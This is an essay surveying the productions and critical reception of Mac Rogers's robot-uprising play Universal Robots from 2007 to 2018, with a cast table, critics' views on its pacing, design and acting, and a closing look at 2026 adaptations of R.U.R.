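Reviewers have described four productions of *Universal Robots*, three in New York and one in San Francisco. Rogers directed the first, a workshop in July 2007 at Manhattan Theatre Source, a small theatre near Washington Square. Riccio heard many fluffed lines but thought that with a few tweaks the play could succeed in a larger theatre. Martin Denton of the website NYTheatre.com was at least as enthusiastic, and the Upcoming listing for the next production quotes his praise for the play's "edge-of-your-seat finish". The script was published in *Plays and Playwrights 2008*.

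The full production ran from 12 February to 7 March 2009. Manhattan Theatre Source presented it in its own building and billed it as the world premiere, according to the theatre's 2008 announcement in *Rock On, Mac Rogers*. TheaterScene.net's *Universal Robots* (2016) mistakenly places the production in the New York Fringe Festival, which took place in August. The mistake may have come from the Fringe playwriting award Rogers won in 2007 for *Hail Satan*. Go See a Show counts the play among the hits in the catalogue of Gideon Productions, Rogers's own company, which wrongly suggests that Gideon produced the 2009 run.

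SFScope estimated the room at twenty feet by thirty, with 50 seats in two tiers around three sides. The actors used the same door as the audience, and people in the lower tier sometimes had to move to avoid being stepped on. Rosemary Andress directed, with a new set and what Jamespeak called minor revisions to the script. At least seven of the ten actors had been in the workshop. Harrison thought the closeness pulled the audience into the story and made the ending more satisfying.

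Gideon Productions revived the play from 3 to 26 June 2016 at the Sheen Center, a larger venue on Bleecker Street, with Jordana Williams directing. Only Jason Howard and Tarantino Smith returned from the 2009 cast. The most recent reviewed production seems to be Quantum Dragon Theatre's in San Francisco, which closed on 14 July 2018.

| | 2007 | 2009 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | Manhattan Theatre Source | Manhattan Theatre Source | Sheen Center | Phoenix Theater, San Francisco |
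| Director | Mac Rogers | Rosemary Andress | Jordana Williams | Sam Tillis |
| Karel | David Ian Lee | David Ian Lee | Jorge Cordova | Ava Maag |
| Jo | Jennifer Gordon Thomas | Jennifer Gordon Thomas | Hanna Cheek | Marisa Darabi |
| Rossum | Not named | Nancy Sirianni | Tandy Cronyn | Michaela Greeley |
| Helena | Esther Barlow | Esther Barlow | Brittany N. Williams | Kitty Torres |
| Masaryk | James Wetzel | David Lamberton | Sara Thigpen | Paul Loper |
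| Peroutka | Ben Sulzbach | Ben Sulzbach | Neimah Djourabchi | Dean Koya |
| Baruch | Not named | Ridley Parson | Greg Oliver Bodine | Matt Gunnison |
| Radosh and Radius | Jason Howard | Jason Howard | Jason Howard | Louel Senores |
| Source for the cast | Riccio | Upcoming | CultureCatch | Gardner |

### Why revive it, and what changed

Rogers told Go See a Show that a playwright needs a good reason to think anybody wants to see a show again. His reason was that people had "never stopped talking" to him about some of his plays. Sean Williams, the producer, added that the world had changed since the first production, so the play could be relevant in a different way.

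Critics connected the play to current events. Surreal Time Press reviewed the revival a few days after what was then the deadliest mass shooting in US history, and mentioned the shooting, a crude election campaign and more than a decade of war. The café debate between Masaryk and the communist Vaclavek reminded McGovern of the same election, and he was struck by how far modern rulers are from their people.

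McGovern called the script "revived and revised", but the only definite change reviewers identify is that Rossum takes on her dead husband's identity less openly. Surreal Time Press thought this let Tandy Cronyn make her less irascible, but Sacks found her "infernally stubborn" and My Entertainment World called her ill-tempered.

The casting of Sara Thigpen as Masaryk, who is still a man in the story, attracted more comment. Sacks saw no reason for it, but Solis found it especially poignant during a sexist presidential election. CultureCatch noted that it turned Masaryk's conflict with Rossum into a struggle between two powerful women, each fighting for a dream. Even Block, who disliked most of the revival, thought Thigpen was exceptional, "reserved yet authoritative".

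Surreal Time Press's critic had seen the 2009 production, but Masaryk's Christianity and Karel's uncertainty about his own beliefs made a strong impression only in 2016, which the critic credited largely to Jorge Cordova's inquiring Karel. In one scene, Karel tries to show the president a short story, the closest thing he has to a prayer. J.B. Spins had already counted the two men's conversations about faith among the high points of the 2009 production, so the material was there before Cordova took the part.

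### A slow first act and a great many ideas

Riccio complained in 2007 that the early scenes felt like asides to the main story and made the play's two halves quite disparate. Critics made much the same complaint in 2016. Caster wrote that everything before Helena unveils her automaton "feels like a preface, and there's too much of it". Block observed that the robots are probably why people have come. TheaterScene.net blamed the director for letting the talk slow the plot. In a longer extract on *Universal Robots*, Show-Score's page of excerpts from the 2016 reviews, the same reviewer called the first act "a bit of a soporific" and the second electrifying.

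The reviewers of 2009 hardly mention this. J.B. Spins compared the café debates to Tom Stoppard's and thought the play felt much shorter than it was. SFScope said that the actors drew the audience in quickly. Andress may have set a brisker pace, and it is harder to lose attention when the actors are so close. These reviewers also wrote mostly for blogs and specialist sites, so they may have been unusually willing to listen to an hour of political theory. But critics made the complaint when Rogers himself directed the play and again when Williams did, which suggests that the script is at least part of the cause.

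Surreal Time Press offers the best defence of the café scenes. Jorge Cordova's charm wins the audience over to Karel's idealism, which they must share to feel its consequences. This justifies the time spent with Karel, but it is a weaker defence of the opening argument about communism, which, as Sacks notes, takes place among characters who later fade out of the story. Rogers could probably trim that argument, as long as he kept the quarrel over political killing, which returns during the war.

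Critics also disagreed about whether the play had too many ideas. The New York Times thought it seemed like a young writer's script, "overstuffed with ideas", with at least a couple of apparent endings before the real one. In 2009, Jamespeak had called the play dense but said it didn't feel overstuffed. OffOffOnline's critic of the revival admired the play's questions but suspected there were too many for one sitting. The Village Voice found the writing unpolished and sometimes unsubtle, but serious throughout and never pompous.

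The letter from the man who wants a child-shaped robot shows why people disagree, since the story soon moves on from it. Surreal Time Press still thought it one of the more interesting monologues and praised Tarantino Smith's handling of it. A spectator who wants each problem argued through will be disappointed. But the letters also have to show requests overtaking a society faster than anyone can think about them, and a long debate over each would spoil that.

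Helen Shaw gave the revival three stars out of five in Time Out and was more impressed by the writing than by the storytelling. She called the text "truly multivalent and rich" but less assured than *The Honeycomb Trilogy*, Rogers's three plays about an alien invasion, which Gideon had staged to acclaim the year before. Block also found *Universal Robots*, the older work, flimsy beside the trilogy, but admitted that someone seeing it with fresh eyes might think differently.

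### The 2016 design and acting

The larger theater that Riccio had wanted for the play brought its own problems. The 2009 production had almost no scenery, but at the Sheen Center, Shaw thought Sandy Yaklin's set looked stranded and compared its painted walls to the work of a high-school drama club. Block complained of crowded stage pictures in the café and bad sightlines when actors used the upper level. He had also hoped the robots would wear something better than turtlenecks. He liked the propaganda posters by Pete Boisvert and Rebecca Comtois, whose style carried over into the set. Boisvert and Comtois also did the scenic painting that Shaw found amateurish.

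Others enjoyed the same set. Dreskin described how the company moved a few large set pieces around to make different rooms, and felt like a fly on the wall in each. Surreal Time Press admired the rolling backdrops, the theatre's own catwalks and the patterns of light on the back wall, and thought the industrial look helped make it believable that robots were putting on the show.

The play's robots are performing a ritual and needn't be good at theatre, which could excuse some of the production's rough edges. The Village Voice went further and suggested that the "slapdash imprecision" would probably have delighted the Čapeks. But the ritual premise doesn't help a spectator who can't see an actor. Shaw had also noticed a hint of the "enthusiast-amateur" in earlier Gideon shows, which had no such premise to explain it.

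She extended this criticism to the acting and thought even the leading performers seemed uneasy. A day later, The New York Times found the cast of ten "immediately impressive in their ease". The two reviewers may have seen different performances. Caster, who went to an early preview, thought some of the actors had not yet found the right level between human and cartoon, but expected them to find it. Sacks sometimes found it hard to tell who was who because actors kept changing roles without much change of costume.

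Hanna Cheek won the most consistent praise after Howard. Caster called her a brilliant listener, whose feelings are clear even when Jo mostly watches. My Entertainment World saw little chemistry between Karel and Helena, so audiences remembered the love story between a woman and a machine instead. The New York Times called that love story the play's "surprising center", by design as well as through the two performances.

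### Jason Howard's Radius

Howard had played Radius since the workshop, where Riccio thought he stole the show and joked that his "upgrades" were the most apparent in the cast. SFScope reported that he was impressive enough in 2009 for New York magazine to run an article about him. Jamespeak's reviewer ended by asking how he did the voice.

Howard also impressed reviewers who had doubts about the revival. My Entertainment World questioned whether the best things in the play were Rogers's own, but praised the physical and emotional range of Howard's acting. The Village Voice found him "fearsomely forceful" and thought a performance that good would make any production a major one. Sacks thought him awkward as the waiter but so superb as the robot that the other actors playing robots seemed weak beside him. That contrast has a drawback in a play about mass production, where Radius ought to seem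 like one of many.

Block was the exception and called Howard's performance one-dimensional, although he had singled him out as the actor to hire for anything nonhuman. Most of the other reviewers admired how Howard's voice and body become a little more human from scene to scene.

Howard played Radius in all three New York productions, so no critic there could judge the part without him. In San Francisco, Gardner thought that Louel Senores brought fire to both roles, though he praised the robot's methodical, mechanical responses rather than any gradual change. He still recommended the play highly, and this small test suggests that it can work with another actor.

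### Rogers and his critics on real robots

Caster begins her review with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that the real risk from AI is competence, not malice. A superintelligent machine would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. She contrasts this with Rogers's remark in a New York Times interview that anyone who knows how long it takes to get a robot across a room is not going to be scared of robots turning against people. Caster concedes that robotic salamanders and vacuum cleaners aren't frightening, but she thinks the play shows how a series of harmless steps could lead to the world Hawking feared.

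Rogers and Hawking may disagree less than she implies. Rogers was talking about how slowly robots moved, and Hawking's argument doesn't depend on machines being able to walk. Rogers's plot doesn't depend on movement either, since Helena's automaton can walk from the start and is harmless.

Hawking's warning also fits Sulla's cold reasoning better than it fits the traumatised Radius, because if Radius wants people dead, he may be acting out of malice.

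Rogers told Inverse that he doesn't expect the play's outcome in real life. After a discussion with a panel of roboticists, he thought peaceful integration was much more likely than genocide. He said people were already comfortable with technology in their hands, and he hoped his next play would be about a merger of humans and robots. But he also accepted that the steps leading to the play's disaster might already be under way. This is a little hard to reconcile with his optimism, because his characters find each of those steps reasonable too. Inverse's critic was more worried, and called the play blatantly alarmist at times but doubted that this was the moment to ask for nuance.

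By 2018, Sam Tillis, the San Francisco company's director, saw a different danger in the growth of the military-industrial complex, which he thought made the play completely relevant.

Gardner reports that Tillis reached this view during rehearsals. Gardner was thinking more of mobile phones, driverless cars and internet shopping. Tillis's comparison is closer to the plot, since Rogers's robots become killers through a decision about war.

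### R.U.R. in 2026

Other playwrights returned to *R.U.R.* itself in 2026, and one used a frame much like Rogers's. In Krista Knight's *Я.U.Robot*, which Vanderbilt University staged in Nashville in April, an American debutante sets off a robot uprising, and a century later the ruling machines try to put on the first robot play, *Rise of the Robots*, according to BroadwayWorld's *Vanderbilt University Theatre to Stage Я.U.ROBOT in Nashville* (2026). Rogers's robots perform every year to remember, whereas Knight's have a carefully engineered version of history, which breaks down when emotion and their own obsolescence intrude. Ella Road's *Robota or Prove You're Not*, which the theatre company Headlong performed in Oxford in July, also has a self-aware frame, which includes a joke that such stories always seem to end in apocalypse. There is no evidence that either writer drew on Rogers. Road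 worked from a literal translation by Rajendra Chitnis, who explains in the University of Oxford's *Reimagined Czech classic launches Schwarzman Theatre* (2026) that she turned much of Čapek's offstage action into a love triangle and focused on AI that people mistake for human. He argues that Čapek cared more about how people dehumanise one another to exploit them.
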